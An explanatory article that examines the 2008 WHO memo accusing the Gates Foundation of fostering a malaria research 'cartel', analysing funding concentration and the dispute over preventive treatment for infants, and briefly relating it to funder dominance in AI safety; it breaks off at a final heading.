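# The Gates Foundation and malaria research: what the 2008 "cartel" complaint shows about fields with one main funder

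## What did the WHO malaria chief complain of in 2008, and how dominant was the foundation?

In February 2008 the New York Times reported on an internal memo by Arata Kochi, the head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme. Kochi complained that money from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation had tied many leading malaria scientists into a "cartel", and that independent reviews of research were becoming hard to get. The foundation disagreed. WHO's spokeswoman called the memo the view of one department.

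The episode raises the question of how far an outsider can trust agreement among a field's experts when one funder pays for a large part of the field. The same question arises in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. One philanthropic funder in that field, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), is much larger than the rest.

Malaria is a parasitic disease that people catch from mosquito bites. It killed at least 890,000 people in poor countries in 2004, most of them children under five. Patients there cannot pay enough to cover a drug company's research costs, and by the late 1990s drug makers had largely abandoned the field. Governments and charities paid for most of the remaining research.

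The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations health agency. It advises governments, evaluates treatments, runs a network of laboratories and sends teams to outbreaks, but it funds little research itself. Its malaria department, the Global Malaria Programme, makes recommendations to member states on matters such as which drugs to use and who should receive them.

The Gates Foundation, based in Seattle, makes grants to other organisations. Most of its money comes from Bill Gates's fortune and from shares given by the investor Warren Buffett. Stuckler, Basu and McKee (2011), in *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, listed its 2008 assets at $29.7 billion, compared with $11 billion for the Ford Foundation, the next largest in the United States. They also put the Gates Foundation's financing above WHO's entire budget.

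Kochi's complaint centred on peer review, in which other specialists judge a research proposal before a funder pays for it, or a finding before a journal prints it. The reviewers have to know the subject and should have nothing to gain from the verdict. Such reviewers are hard to find in a small specialty, because those who know the subject best are usually the applicant's collaborators or rivals.

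### The memo and its claims

Kochi wrote the memo late in 2007 and sent it to WHO's director general, Margaret Chan, who saw it that year but did not respond. In February 2008 someone circulated it to the heads of several WHO departments and asked in a note whether they were having similar struggles with the foundation. The New York Times obtained a copy, and its reporter Donald McNeil (2008) quoted from it on 16 February in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*.

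Three separate claims run through the passages he quoted.

1. Linked funding: the research money of many leading malaria scientists depends on that of others in the same group. Each therefore "has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others", and independent reviews of research proposals are becoming hard to get.
2. Results into policy: the foundation is determined that WHO should base its recommendations on research the foundation favours and has paid for. Kochi's example was intermittent preventive treatment in infants (IPTi), in which babies receive doses of an antimalarial drug at their routine vaccination visits.
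3. Closed decisions: the foundation decides behind closed doors and is "accountable to none other than itself".

These claims concern different people, so one can be true while another is false. Claim 1 is about what scientists stand to lose. Claim 2 is about how the foundation's staff and grantees behaved towards WHO. Claim 3 is about how a private foundation governs itself, and it would hold even if every malaria reviewer were impartial.

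Kochi put the word "cartel" in quotation marks, and it is stronger than his argument. In economics, a cartel is a group of sellers who agree to stop competing. Kochi instead described a structure that requires no agreement. If scientist A's next grant depends on the success of a programme that also pays scientist B, A has a reason to go easy on B's proposal, and B has the same reason to go easy on A's. Kochi wrote that the foundation's money was crucial and that its consequences were "largely unintended".

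A common funding arrangement can create such ties. Much of the money for neglected diseases passes through product development partnerships, which are non-profit bodies that distribute donors' money among university and company teams working on a drug or vaccine. Moran, Guzman and colleagues (2009), in *Neglected Disease Research and Development*, found that 23% of donor funding for these diseases went through such partnerships in 2007. Teams in the same partnership depend on each other's success to some extent, because a donor who loses faith in the product may stop funding all of them. That makes claim 1 plausible, but it doesn't establish how many malaria reviewers were in that position or whether any of them softened a review.

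### The replies

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, told McNeil that the foundation did not second-guess or "hold captive" the scientists it backed, and that it encouraged a lot of external review. The first point responds to a charge of coercion, which Kochi had not made in claim 1. A reviewer whose own grant is tied to the applicant's has an interest in the outcome even if nobody at the foundation pressures him. The Roll Back Malaria partnership's guidelines, which Stuckler and colleagues quote as WHO's definition, state explicitly that a conflict of interest can exist even if nothing improper results from it.

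Yamada's remark about external review comes closer to answering claim 1. If the foundation sent proposals to reviewers who had no stake in its malaria grants, claim 1 is false for those proposals. But Kochi's point was that such reviewers were becoming scarce, and an outside review isn't independent if the foundation also funds the reviewer. Yamada did not say in the article who the reviewers were or who paid them, so his remark doesn't settle the matter.

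Christine McNab, a spokeswoman for Chan, responded for WHO. She said that the memo was "the view of one department, not the W.H.O.'s view", that relations with the foundation were cordial, and that WHO's policies came from committees whose members included people besides Gates-financed scientists. With this last point she partly answered claim 2, but she also admitted that Gates-financed scientists sat on the committees, which WHO could hardly have avoided in a field of this size.

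Nobody in McNeil's article specifically answered claim 3, which is largely right about private foundations. Stuckler and colleagues explain that the founders, executives and board typically set the rules for grants. The people affected by the grants have no vote and no automatic way to object. American law requires a foundation to qualify for its tax exemption and forbids it to operate for private benefit, so "none other than itself" is a slight exaggeration. Stuckler and colleagues add that foundations get less scrutiny than governments do, partly because critics feel they are attacking their own source of funding.

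Other critics made the same complaint about accountability. David McCoy analysed the $8.95 billion that the foundation gave to about 1,100 health organisations between 1998 and 2007. He found that nearly two-thirds had gone to 20 of them, and concluded that nothing held the foundation's influence "to public account". In a rejoinder in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Philip Stevens of the International Policy Network called McCoy an activist with a record of criticising private involvement in health, which does not refute the two-thirds figure.

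The harshest words in McNeil's article came from Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa and a critic of many players in malaria control. He called Kochi's memo "dead right" and said that the Gates-financed policy groups he knew were cowed into "stomach-churning group think". In his view, scientists feared the foundation's chief of malaria, Regina Rabinovich, whom he called "autocratic", rather than the foundation itself. Rabinovich declined to respond. Yamada called the description "unfortunate and inaccurate", said that Attaran was not a grantee of hers, and added that an extremely knowledgeable leader was entitled to an opinion.

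Later retellings can easily confuse Attaran's charge with Kochi's, but the two need different evidence. Attaran alleged self-censorship, meaning that people withhold criticisms they believe for fear of losing money or standing. Kochi alleged a shared interest, which can influence even people who feel no fear and sincerely think well of their colleagues' research. If Attaran was right, one would expect scientists to be more critical in private than in committee. If only Kochi was right, their private and public opinions might match and both be too favourable. Attaran offered his own experience as evidence, and McNeil reported no one else who described the same experience on the record.

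### How good a witness was Kochi?

Kochi, a Japanese physician, ran WHO's tuberculosis programme for about ten years before he took over malaria. In that job he promoted DOTS (directly observed treatment, short course), in which health workers watch patients take their drugs, and it became the internationally recommended way to control tuberculosis. McNeil described him as openly undiplomatic. He won admiration for reorganising the fight against tuberculosis, but WHO then removed him from the tuberculosis post, partly because he had offended donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation.

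Kochi had already lost one job by offending a foundation, so he knew the risk of a second quarrel, which counts in favour of his sincerity. But he may also have been quick to see donors as overbearing, or his manner may have provoked some of the resistance he took for organised opposition. He wrote the memo for his superior, not the press, so he had less reason to play to an audience. Whoever circulated it months later may have had such a reason, but McNeil did not report who that was.

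He also had a department to defend. WHO spends little on research and depends on governments taking its advice seriously, so a rich foundation that generated evidence and pressed for its use threatened WHO's influence. Some scientists were saying privately that the foundation was "creating its own W.H.O.", pointing to its $105 million grant for a new institute in Seattle that would evaluate treatments and rank health systems. McNeil reported hints over several months that WHO felt threatened.

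Kochi also disagreed with the foundation's strategy. The foundation aimed to eradicate malaria, and Kochi thought talk of eradication was counterproductive. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008), a summary of another New York Times report, appeared less than three weeks after the memo story. In it, Kochi accused the foundation of pressing scientists to follow its approach and argued that donors would do better to spend the money on mosquito nets. He was by then openly arguing about how malaria money should be spent, and people in such disputes are apt to think that those who agree with the other side do so because of its money.

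This suggests how much weight to put on each claim, but it doesn't show that he was wrong. He was well placed to know about claim 1, since he was the one who found reviews hard to obtain, and about the part of claim 2 that concerns pressure on his own department. He had no inside view of how the foundation made its decisions, and he hedged claim 3 with the words "as far as can be seen".

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) and Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* both retell the New York Times story, so neither is a second source for the memo. McNab's reply is better confirmation, because in it WHO acknowledged that the memo existed and that Chan had seen it.

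### How much of malaria research did the foundation pay for?

McNeil reported that the foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000. In the late 1990s, he wrote, the whole world had spent as little as $84 million a year, most of it from the US military and health institutes and from European governments and foundations.

The $1.2 billion is a total over about eight years, while the $84 million is for a single year. Spread evenly, the foundation's total comes to roughly $150 million a year, so it alone was spending nearly twice what everyone together had spent a decade earlier. The $84 million is too uncertain for a more exact comparison. Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009) uses the same number and says spending tripled in the Gates era, which would make about $250 million a year, but Moran and colleagues counted $468.5 million for 2007.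 The most likely explanation is that the counts include different things.

Moran's figure comes from G-FINDER, an annual survey of research and development (R&D) on diseases of the developing world, which began with data for 2007. The survey is the best available measure of who pays for malaria research. The surveyors asked funders what grants they had paid out that year, excluding promises and gifts in kind, and checked the answers against what recipients said they had received. For companies, they counted staff and direct project costs. The survey combines all companies' spending into one figure for confidentiality.

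The Gates Foundation commissioned the survey and still funds it, which is awkward when the survey is used to measure the foundation's dominance. Sources in this field that the foundation does not fund are hard to find. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), which covers 2023, also acknowledges core funding from Open Philanthropy. There is no sign that this funding biases the malaria shares, which are based on figures reported by many organisations. Missing company data is a more likely source of error. Two large drug firms, Merck and Wyeth, gave no data for 2007 and a third gave only part, so industry's true share that year was probably somewhat higher and the foundation's somewhat lower.

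According to the survey, the foundation was the largest malaria funder in 2007, the year Kochi wrote, giving $124.5 million, or 26.6% of the total. Industry as a whole gave 19.4%, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave 18.0%. The foundation's share rose to 32.1% in 2008.

The foundation is no longer the largest funder of malaria research. In 2023 the NIH provided 29% of the $690 million total and the foundation 26%, according to Impact Global Health. For 2024, *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally* (Wanyoike, 2025), an infographic in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, gives the NIH 27%, industry 25% and the foundation 24%. Wanyoike names no source, but the figures probably come from the next round of Impact Global Health's G-FINDER survey, because they use its categories and the amounts are close to those for 2023.

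A single number for how concentrated a field is makes these years easier to compare. The concentration index, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares of all funders:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share of the total, written as a fraction, s₂ is the second's, and so on through all n funders. H is 1 with a single funder and 0.10 with ten equal funders (10 × 0.1²). Squaring makes large funders count for much more than small ones. For example, a funder with 30% of the money adds 0.09 to H, while one with 3% adds less than 0.001. One divided by H gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

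For 2007, the foundation contributes 0.071 to H, industry 0.038 and the NIH 0.032. All the other funders together add about 0.014, which brings H to about 0.15, the value it would have with six or seven equal funders. For 2024, the three large shares contribute 0.193. Wanyoike does not list the small funders, but in Statista's *Percentage of select major funders for malaria research and development worldwide*, which covers 2022, the largest of them had 2.9%, and together they would add only about 0.004. That puts H for 2024 just under 0.20, equivalent to about five equal funders.

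| | 2007 | 2008 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 26.6% | 32.1% | 24% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 18.0% | 19.3% | 27% |
| Industry, all companies together | 19.4% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Concentration index, industry counted as one funder | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Concentration index, industry left out | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Counting industry as one funder makes the field look more concentrated than it is, because industry is many companies. If each company were too small to affect the index, it would be about 0.12 in 2007 and 0.13 in 2024. But much of what companies report is spending on their own programmes, which a university scientist can't apply for, so leaving industry out gives a better idea of the choices such a scientist faced. Without industry, the foundation provided 33% of the money in 2007, 39% in 2008 and about 32% in 2024.

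By any of these counts, malaria research funding is somewhat more concentrated now than when Kochi complained, but the foundation is not the cause. Its share has slipped while those of the NIH and industry have grown. Mid-sized funders have also pulled back. According to Impact Global Health, the number of funders giving at least $10 million to malaria research fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023, partly because public bodies in the United States and Britain made cuts.

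The index also doesn't measure what the foundation changed most, which was the size of the field and who its largest funder was. If the foundation's money is removed from the 2007 figures and everyone else is assumed to have spent the same, H is 0.16, no lower than with the foundation included. (With industry left out, H is 0.16 without the foundation and 0.18 with it.) Malaria research would have been a smaller field, with the NIH and the drug companies as its largest funders. Twelve funders had already provided 88% of the money in a survey published in 2005.

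Between 2007 and 2008, the survey's malaria total grew by $73 million after inflation, and the foundation accounted for $49 million of that increase, or two-thirds. A laboratory that wanted to expand, or a young researcher looking for a first large grant, would have found the foundation much more dominant than its share of the total suggests.

### A moderate share of the field, most of a subfield

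Here, a single-funder field means one where a
 single funder pays for so much of the work that most researchers could not replace its money. Malaria research as a whole doesn't fit that description well. A scientist who fell out with the foundation in 2008 could still apply to the NIH, the US Department of Defense, the Wellcome Trust, the European Commission or the UK Medical Research Council, which together provided about 38% of total funding.

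But nobody works on malaria as a whole. People work on vaccines, on the chemistry of one class of drugs, or on how to dose infants. A funder's share of the field is an average of its shares in all of these subfields, weighted by how much money each one takes:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

S is the funder's share of the whole field, each w is one subfield's fraction of the total money, and each s is the funder's share of that subfield. Because S is an average, a funder with S at 27% may hold 27% of every subfield, or 100% of subfields that make up 27% of the budget and nothing elsewhere. The concentration index, H, can also obscure this difference. Suppose a field has four equal subfields, each paid for entirely by a different funder. H is 0.25 for the whole field, which looks like healthy variety, but it is 1 within each subfield, where researchers have no other funder to turn to.

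Small subfields are especially vulnerable to dominance by one funder, because a large funder can cover them with a small share of its budget. Moran and colleagues report that in 2007 the world spent $17.7 million on products against mosquitoes and $1.6 million on malaria diagnostics. The foundation could have paid for both with less than a sixth of its malaria money, though the figures don't show that it did.

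Some of the survey's results show that the foundation's decisions could sharply raise or cut funding for a subfield, even though it supplied only about a quarter of the field's money. When spending on mosquito control more than doubled between 2008 and 2009, the foundation accounted for nearly 90% of the increase. In 2023 total malaria funding rose by 9%, but funding for biologics (medicines such as antibodies, made from living cells) nearly halved, from $27 million to $15 million. Impact Global Health attributed both that fall and the previous year's sharp rise to the Gates Foundation.

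The foundation gave 83% of all philanthropic money for neglected-disease research in 2023, according to *Smart Decisions*. A proposal that is too risky for a government agency and has no market to attract a company therefore has almost no possible funder besides the foundation.

IPTi, the example Kochi chose, was a narrow line of work of this kind, and the G-FINDER survey doesn't show the foundation's share of it. The survey sorts money by disease, product and stage of research. It leaves out advocacy, as well as research on health systems and on putting existing tools into practice, unless that research concerns new products. So the 27% figure is least informative about the work claim 2 concerns, which is gathering evidence on how to use a medicine and then arguing for a recommendation.

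Claim 1 has to be tested at the same scale. To review a trial in infants, WHO needs people who know the drug and the age group and have run similar trials, and there may be only a few dozen of them. If one funder supports most of them, independent reviewers are scarce for that question even if they are plentiful in malaria research as a whole.

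## What happened in the dispute over preventive malaria treatment for infants?

Kochi's example of favoured research becoming policy was IPTi, the preventive treatment for infants. In the passages McNeil quoted, Kochi wrote that it had become "less and less straightforward" for WHO to recommend IPTi, but that the agency's objections met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it backed. Academics in London later interviewed dozens of the people involved, so there is much more evidence about this dispute than about anything else in the memo.

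### How IPTi works, and what worried WHO

Infants get a full course of treatment at each of three vaccination visits, whether or not they have malaria. The CDC, the US public health agency, gives the usual ages as 10 weeks, 14 weeks and about 9 months. The standard drug is sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine (SP), a cheap older combination also known as Fansidar. The programme needs no delivery system of its own because parents already bring their babies in for vaccines.

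Each dose kills parasites already in the blood, then stays in the body for some weeks and blocks new infections. *Mode of action and choice of antimalarial drugs for intermittent preventive treatment* (2009) concludes that IPTi works mainly by blocking new infections. Once the drug wears off, the child can catch malaria again, which is partly deliberate. O'Meara, Breman and McKenzie explained in *The promise and potential challenges of intermittent preventive treatment for malaria* (2005) that infections between treatments let the child develop immunity.

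WHO's scientists doubted the treatment for several reasons. Parasites resistant to SP were spreading, and resistance harms infants more than adults. *Evidence use for global health policy development* (D'Souza, 2018) reports a malaria expert as saying that a pregnant woman has some immunity from earlier infections and may still benefit from a failing drug, while an infant has no such immunity.

SP also contains a sulfa drug, which in rare cases causes a deadly reaction. Doctors accept such a risk more readily when treating a sick child, but most infants are healthy when they receive IPTi. By October 2006, according to D'Souza, trial staff had recorded severe skin reactions in 5 of 3,967 infants on SP and 1 of 3,988 on a placebo. Even if SP made no difference, six cases would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the gap was real,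 SP caused roughly one extra severe reaction per 1,000 infants, or 1,000 in a country that treated a million. The trials were too small to rule out either possibility.

Another concern was rebound, in which children who were protected for a while have less immunity and get more malaria once the treatment stops. O'Meara and her colleagues at the NIH raised both rebound and drug resistance in 2005, more than two years before Kochi's memo, so WHO did not invent these concerns to resist the foundation.

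### The Consortium and its timetable

Interest in IPTi began with a trial in Ifakara, Tanzania, which David Schellenberg and colleagues published in 2001. They randomly assigned 350 infants to SP and 351 to a placebo and counted episodes of malaria. The usual measure of success is protective efficacy, the percentage by which a treatment cuts the rate of malaria episodes:

protective efficacy = 1 − (rate with treatment ÷ rate with placebo)

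In the trial, preventive treatment cut malaria cases in infants by 59% and cases of anaemia, which malaria often causes, by half. The children still had some protection in their second year. WHO's own tropical disease research programme had paid for the trial. Few other tools against malaria were available at the time, since chloroquine, the main drug in Africa, was failing and WHO had not yet recommended insecticide-treated nets.

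In 2003 the Ifakara researchers joined other research groups and staff from WHO and UNICEF to form the IPTi Consortium. D'Souza puts the foundation's grant at $28 million. The foundation was also a member of the Consortium and took part in its key meetings, so it both paid for the research and helped run the campaign for the treatment's use.

The researchers promised in their grant proposal to have enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005 and to get IPTi into practice by the end of 2008. They called the 2005 date the "green line". One of them later told interviewers that people had taken this to mean green for go, and that the biggest error had been assuming the data would support a recommendation.

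In 2005 the foundation also agreed to pay for a Policy Platform inside WHO's malaria department, which would prepare the trial evidence for WHO's expert review. The Platform belonged to both the Consortium and WHO. Its founding proposal had the subheading "Planning for Success", and D'Souza quotes a line from it saying that the programme "assumes that the research evidence on IPTi will be favourable". An office within the agency that was supposed to judge the evidence therefore had a budget and a work plan based on a favourable verdict. This went beyond the normal practice of scheduling research and telling policymakers when to expect results.

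WHO had agreed to all this. Its staff helped found the Consortium, and the Platform proposal was a WHO document. One interviewee was indignant when WHO later decided it should not have taken part, but changed their mind after working at WHO and seeing why the review had to be independent.

### Endorsement, retreat and a second opinion

WHO's expert group on malaria drugs first considered IPTi in October 2006. It looked at 11 studies, including six trials of SP in infants, three of which had not yet been published in a journal. Cruz and Walt's 2013 study of the dispute, *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy*, quotes the group's conclusion that where SP still worked "the benefits of IPTi using SP appear to outweigh the risks". The group's recommendation was conditional on close monitoring and further review as more data arrived. A second committee endorsed it in December, and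 a third still had to consider it.

That last committee was due to meet in May 2007, but WHO cancelled the meeting because final results had come in from two trials in Ghana, at Kumasi and Tamale. Researchers there reported some rebound in anaemia, as well as severe skin reactions that might be Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a dangerous condition. The German government had funded both trials, and a Berlin university hospital had co-funded the one in Tamale.

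In June 2007 the foundation asked the US Institute of Medicine, a non-governmental body that advises on health, for an independent assessment. D'Souza describes this as an attempt to speed up a process that the Consortium thought had stalled. According to Cruz and Walt's dates, however, the foundation made the request before WHO's experts had met to consider the Ghanaian results and before WHO gave its revised opinion. The foundation may have wanted the new safety data checked quickly, but several of D'Souza's interviewees found the review irritating or thought it undermined WHO.

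The expert group met again in October 2007 and withdrew its support for IPTi. It still called IPTi promising but could not recommend general use, given the safety concerns and uncertainty about how well SP worked against severe malaria, anaemia and highly resistant parasites. It proposed another review in 2008. Kochi wrote his memo soon after the October meeting, before the Institute of Medicine had reported, so he cannot have been angry about the institute's verdict.

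People in the Consortium saw the same events differently. They told Cruz and Walt that WHO's review lacked transparency, that its members were not always suitable, and that the director, Kochi, who had introduced the multi-stage review system, had too much influence over it. They believed he had reservations about IPTi and saw him as the powerful figure whose preferences were distorting the science.

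The Institute of Medicine published *Assessment of the Role of Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria in Infants* in July 2008. Its committee called IPTi with SP a promising strategy for infants in areas of moderate or high transmission and "worthy of continued investment". It warned about drug supply, resistance and whether communities would accept the treatment.

The committee had some independence from the Consortium. Its chair, Myron Levine, came from the University of Maryland, and the Institute of Medicine drew other members from universities, the US Army's research institute and the NIH. They included Joel Breman, who had co-written the 2005 paper about rebound and resistance. But leading Consortium researchers presented the evidence, according to the Institute of Medicine's published agenda, and D'Souza reports that some interviewees found the favourable result unsurprising.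 She also notes that the committee urged the Consortium to get an outside audit of the data behind its combined results, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to please its sponsor.

Two expert panels reviewed largely the same data within a year and reached different conclusions, though they mostly agreed on the facts. The Institute's committee thought the benefit was clear enough to go ahead and deal with the risks along the way, while WHO's experts wanted the risks settled first. WHO also had to answer to its member states if the drug harmed healthy babies, and Cruz and Walt found that several interviewees from developing countries sympathised with its caution.

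The argument continued in public. In a May 2008 blog post, *IPTi still in limbo, doubts remain*, the public health specialist Bill Brieger pointed to a new Cochrane review (a systematic summary of trials) that raised the possibility of long-term harm. The Lancet endorsed the Institute's findings in a July editorial. In October it printed a reply, *Intermittent preventive antimalarial treatment in infancy* (2008), which D'Souza and Parkhurst attribute to WHO's expert group in *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (2018).

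By early 2009 Kochi had taken early retirement. The Consortium held its last meeting that January, and its members pressed WHO for another review. The department's acting director agreed, and in April 2009 the expert group recommended that countries consider IPTi in areas with moderate to high transmission. WHO published the policy in March 2010. Robert Newman, who became the department's permanent director, had been a member of the Consortium.

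The experts had better safety data by then. UNICEF had run pilot programmes in six countries with more than 300,000 infants a year, and health workers in a Tanzanian study had given over 80,000 doses. If the 2006 figures had reflected the true rate, and most infants in the pilots got the drug, UNICEF would have seen several hundred severe skin reactions a year. Investigators had also concluded that the Ghanaian cases were probably not Stevens–Johnson syndrome. But UNICEF belonged to the Consortium, and the Consortium's safety panel had assessed the skin reactions, so the reassurance came largely from people who wanted IPTi to go ahead.

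The evidence and the director both changed between the refusal and the recommendation, so nobody can say for certain which mattered more. Interviewees from WHO and the foundation told D'Souza that neither the Institute's report nor pressure from the foundation had affected the decision. Both organizations had reason to say this, since neither would want the foundation to appear to have swayed WHO. The new safety data are still the simpler explanation, because they addressed the main objection the group had raised in 2007.

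### Why the efficacy figure halved

By the time WHO recommended IPTi, its advocates were no longer claiming 59%. Cruz and Walt list who paid for each of the eight trials published between 2001 and 2010. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the result could vary through chance. A negative figure means infants on the drug had more malaria than those on the placebo.

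| Trial and year of publication | Main funders | Protective efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Ifakara, Tanzania, 2001 | WHO research programme | 59% (42 to 72) |
| Navrongo, Ghana, 2005 | UK government | 30% (18 to 41) |
| Manhiça, Mozambique, 2006 | IPTi Consortium, a Spanish bank's foundation | 21% (4 to 35) |
| Kumasi, Ghana, 2007 | German government | 21% (9 to 31) |
| Tamale, Ghana, 2007 | German government, Charité hospital | 32% (20 to 43) |
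| Lambaréné, Gabon, 2007 | IPTi Consortium, German government | 23% (−24 to 52) |
| Korogwe and Same, Tanzania, 2009 | IPTi Consortium | −7% (−46 to 22) |
| Kisumu, Kenya, 2010 (SP plus artesunate) | IPTi Consortium | 26% (6 to 41) |

In a 2009 Lancet paper, John Aponte and colleagues pooled the results of the first six trials in the table, giving more weight to larger and more precise trials. The trials included 7,930 infants in total, according to Medical News Today, and only 9% of them were in the Ifakara trial. The pooled efficacy was 30%. Even a simple average of the six trials is 31%, and the simple average without Ifakara is 25%, about the figure McNeil's experts gave him in 2008.

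A rough calculation shows that 30% is about what one should expect from this treatment. Suppose that the risk of malaria is constant during infancy and that each dose protects the child completely for d days, where d is at least 30. The Ifakara infants got their doses at about 2, 3 and 9 months. Because the doses at 2 and 3 months were only 30 days apart, the protected time comes to 30 + 2d days, out of about 304 days between the first dose and the first birthday:

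protective efficacy ≈ (30 + 2d) ÷ 304

*The Evolving Landscape of Malaria Prevention Strategies*, a 2026 review, cites a Ghanaian study in which protection lasted about 42 days, which would give an efficacy of 38%. *Duration of Protection Against Clinical Malaria Provided by Three Regimens* reports that SP protected infants in the Korogwe and Same trial for only the first month, and 30 days of protection would give 30%. To reach 59%, each dose would have to protect every child completely for about 75 days. Real protection is weaker than the formula assumes. *Therapeutic and prophylactic effect of intermittent preventive anti-malarial treatment in infants* reports that protection in Kumasi and Lambaréné was 71% over the first 61 days after the first dose and under 45% after each later dose.

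It is unclear why the treatment did so well in Ifakara. *Varying efficacy of intermittent preventive treatment for malaria in infants* (Menendez, Schellenberg and colleagues, 2007) compared the Ifakara trial with one in Manhiça, which had used the same protocol and found about a third of the effect. Conditions at the two sites may have differed, and others have looked at whether changes in malaria transmission could explain the Ifakara result. Luck may also have played a part. A result as good as 59% attracts follow-up studies partly because it is unusual, and unusual results tend to shrink when trials are repeated. A member of WHO's expert group told D'Souza that this had happened quite a few times in malaria research.

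The table also gives some evidence on whether the foundation's money biased the results. The four trials with Consortium money found an average benefit of 16%, and the three later trials without it averaged 28%. If Consortium trials had exaggerated the benefit, we would expect their average to be the higher one. Leaving out the Korogwe and Same trial, where resistance to SP was high, raises the Consortium average to 23%. The trials were few and took place in very different settings, so the difference doesn't show that Consortium researchers judged IPTi more strictly than others did. But they published weak results under their own names, and several of them also worked on the analysis that halved the headline figure.

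Researchers had begun lowering expectations before WHO's first review. In August 2006 the Journal of Infectious Diseases published the Manhiça results with a commentary by ter Kuile and Steketee, *Intermittent Preventive Treatment in Infants: Adjusting Expectations and Seeing Opportunity*. Journal readers could already see that the 59% estimate would not hold up.

### A similar treatment with much less conflict

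A few years later, WHO considered a measure similar to IPTi, seasonal malaria chemoprevention (SMC), and the process went far more smoothly. In SMC, children under five get a course of SP and a second drug, amodiaquine, once a month for up to four months during the malaria season. D'Souza and Parkhurst compared the two cases using official and internal documents and 29 interviews from October 2014 to October 2015.

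The interviewees included foundation staff, trial researchers, members of WHO's advisory committees and WHO staff. Nearly all of them had a stake in how the dispute was described, and the interviews took place five years or more after the worst of it. D'Souza herself had managed a $40 million research consortium funded by the foundation and had worked for WHO's malaria department. The account may still be accurate, but it came from participants who had had time to settle on a shared lesson.

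The first trial of seasonal malaria chemoprevention (SMC), in Senegal, gave a protective efficacy of 86% in 2006, and the pooled figure was 75%. SMC researchers met informally with WHO and national malaria programmes in 2008 to find out what evidence was missing, then ran large studies to supply it. They never formed a consortium with a policy goal. WHO's expert group met once, in May 2011, and unanimously recommended SMC. WHO issued the policy in March 2012, after a review by a new advisory committee. The policy came six years after the first SMC trial, while the expert group's endorsement of intermittent preventive treatment in infants (IPTi) came eight years after the first IPTi trial.

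Many interviewees credited the restraint of the SMC researchers, whom they saw as neutral scientists. But WHO had come to regard the IPTi researchers as advocates and to wonder whether they had looked hard enough for side effects. D'Souza and Parkhurst conclude that experts care about the fairness of the process as well as the quality of the evidence.

The difference in results may explain just as much. SMC prevented three-quarters of cases and IPTi under a third, so SMC was easier to agree on. Researchers also tested SMC in the part of West Africa where countries would use it, so the committee did not have to guess whether it would work elsewhere. IPTi researchers tried to cover much of sub-Saharan Africa and got mixed results. Because there are only two cases, and they differed in efficacy, the researchers' conduct, the committee and the director, we cannot tell how much each difference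 contributed.

The foundation also paid for many of the SMC studies, so its money alone did not cause the fight over IPTi. But it was more distant from the SMC research because it was not a member of the group, and that difference fits Kochi's complaint well.

WHO was also stricter about IPTi than about similar treatments. In 2000 it had recommended the same drug, SP, for pregnant women on very little evidence. When the committee considered SMC, it had no long-term data on rebound. Growing resistance to SP had been a reason to delay IPTi, but the committee treated it as a reason to start SMC soon, while the drug still worked in West Africa. SMC's larger benefit justifies some of this difference. D'Souza and Parkhurst say that IPTi's 30% efficacy is not far from that of other accepted tools, but their main comparison is with mosquito nets, which are nearly twice as effective, at 55%.

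### Few countries adopted it

Hardly any country adopted IPTi after the dispute. The 2021 study *Evaluation of health system readiness and coverage of intermittent preventive treatment* calls Sierra Leone "the first and only country" to introduce it on a large scale, although many African countries met WHO's criteria. By contrast, SMC reached 3.2 million children in seven countries within about a year of WHO's recommendation.

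In 2022, WHO revised its guidelines, renaming the treatment perennial malaria chemoprevention and extending it to children up to 24 months old. *Public health impact of current and proposed age-expanded perennial malaria chemoprevention* (2025) lists likely reasons for the poor uptake of the old version: inconsistent results, no significant effect on deaths, a fixed dosing schedule that didn't match every country's vaccine visits, and confusion about which areas qualified. Countries also had to know how common a particular resistance gene was in local parasites, and many did not test for it regularly.

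Some of these are doubts that WHO's experts had raised in 2007. The resistance rule came from their concern about SP. But the dispute may also have discouraged countries from adopting IPTi, and D'Souza and Parkhurst suggest that it damaged IPTi's reputation.

The case for the treatment is still decent. The Sierra Leone study cites seven trials in which IPTi cut malaria by 30%, hospital admissions by 23% and anaemia by 21%, with no severe reactions. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *IPTi for malaria* (2022), called it one of the most promising programmes it was considering, and roughly estimated that donors could usefully spend $50 million to $200 million on it once it was operating at scale. The CDC has estimated that wide use could prevent about 6 million cases and save tens of thousands of lives a year. But nobody has measured such a benefit in practice, and Cruz and Walt note that an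 evaluation in five districts of southern Tanzania found no effect on child survival.

The new name had not solved the problem by late 2025, when *Rethinking a hybrid malaria chemoprevention delivery strategy for children in sub-perennial settings* still described the treatment as effective and safe but historically little used. The study used a computer model to test adding monthly doses during the high-risk season, a combination no country had tried. Sierra Leone has continued the programme. *Causes of mortality and severe morbidity in young children in Sierra Leone* (August 2026) lists perennial chemoprevention as part of the national strategy, alongside nets, treatment and the malaria vaccine. The evidence for SMC remains strong. *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* (2025) reports that the latest meta-analysis found a 73% reduction in uncomplicated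 malaria during the high season.

An earlier WHO recommendation of IPTi would probably have protected few extra children. The expert group endorsed IPTi in October 2006 and again in April 2009, so WHO's caution caused a delay of two and a half years. Many children could have died as a result if countries had been waiting to start, but only one country introduced IPTi on a large scale in the decade after the second endorsement.

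### How the memo's claims hold up

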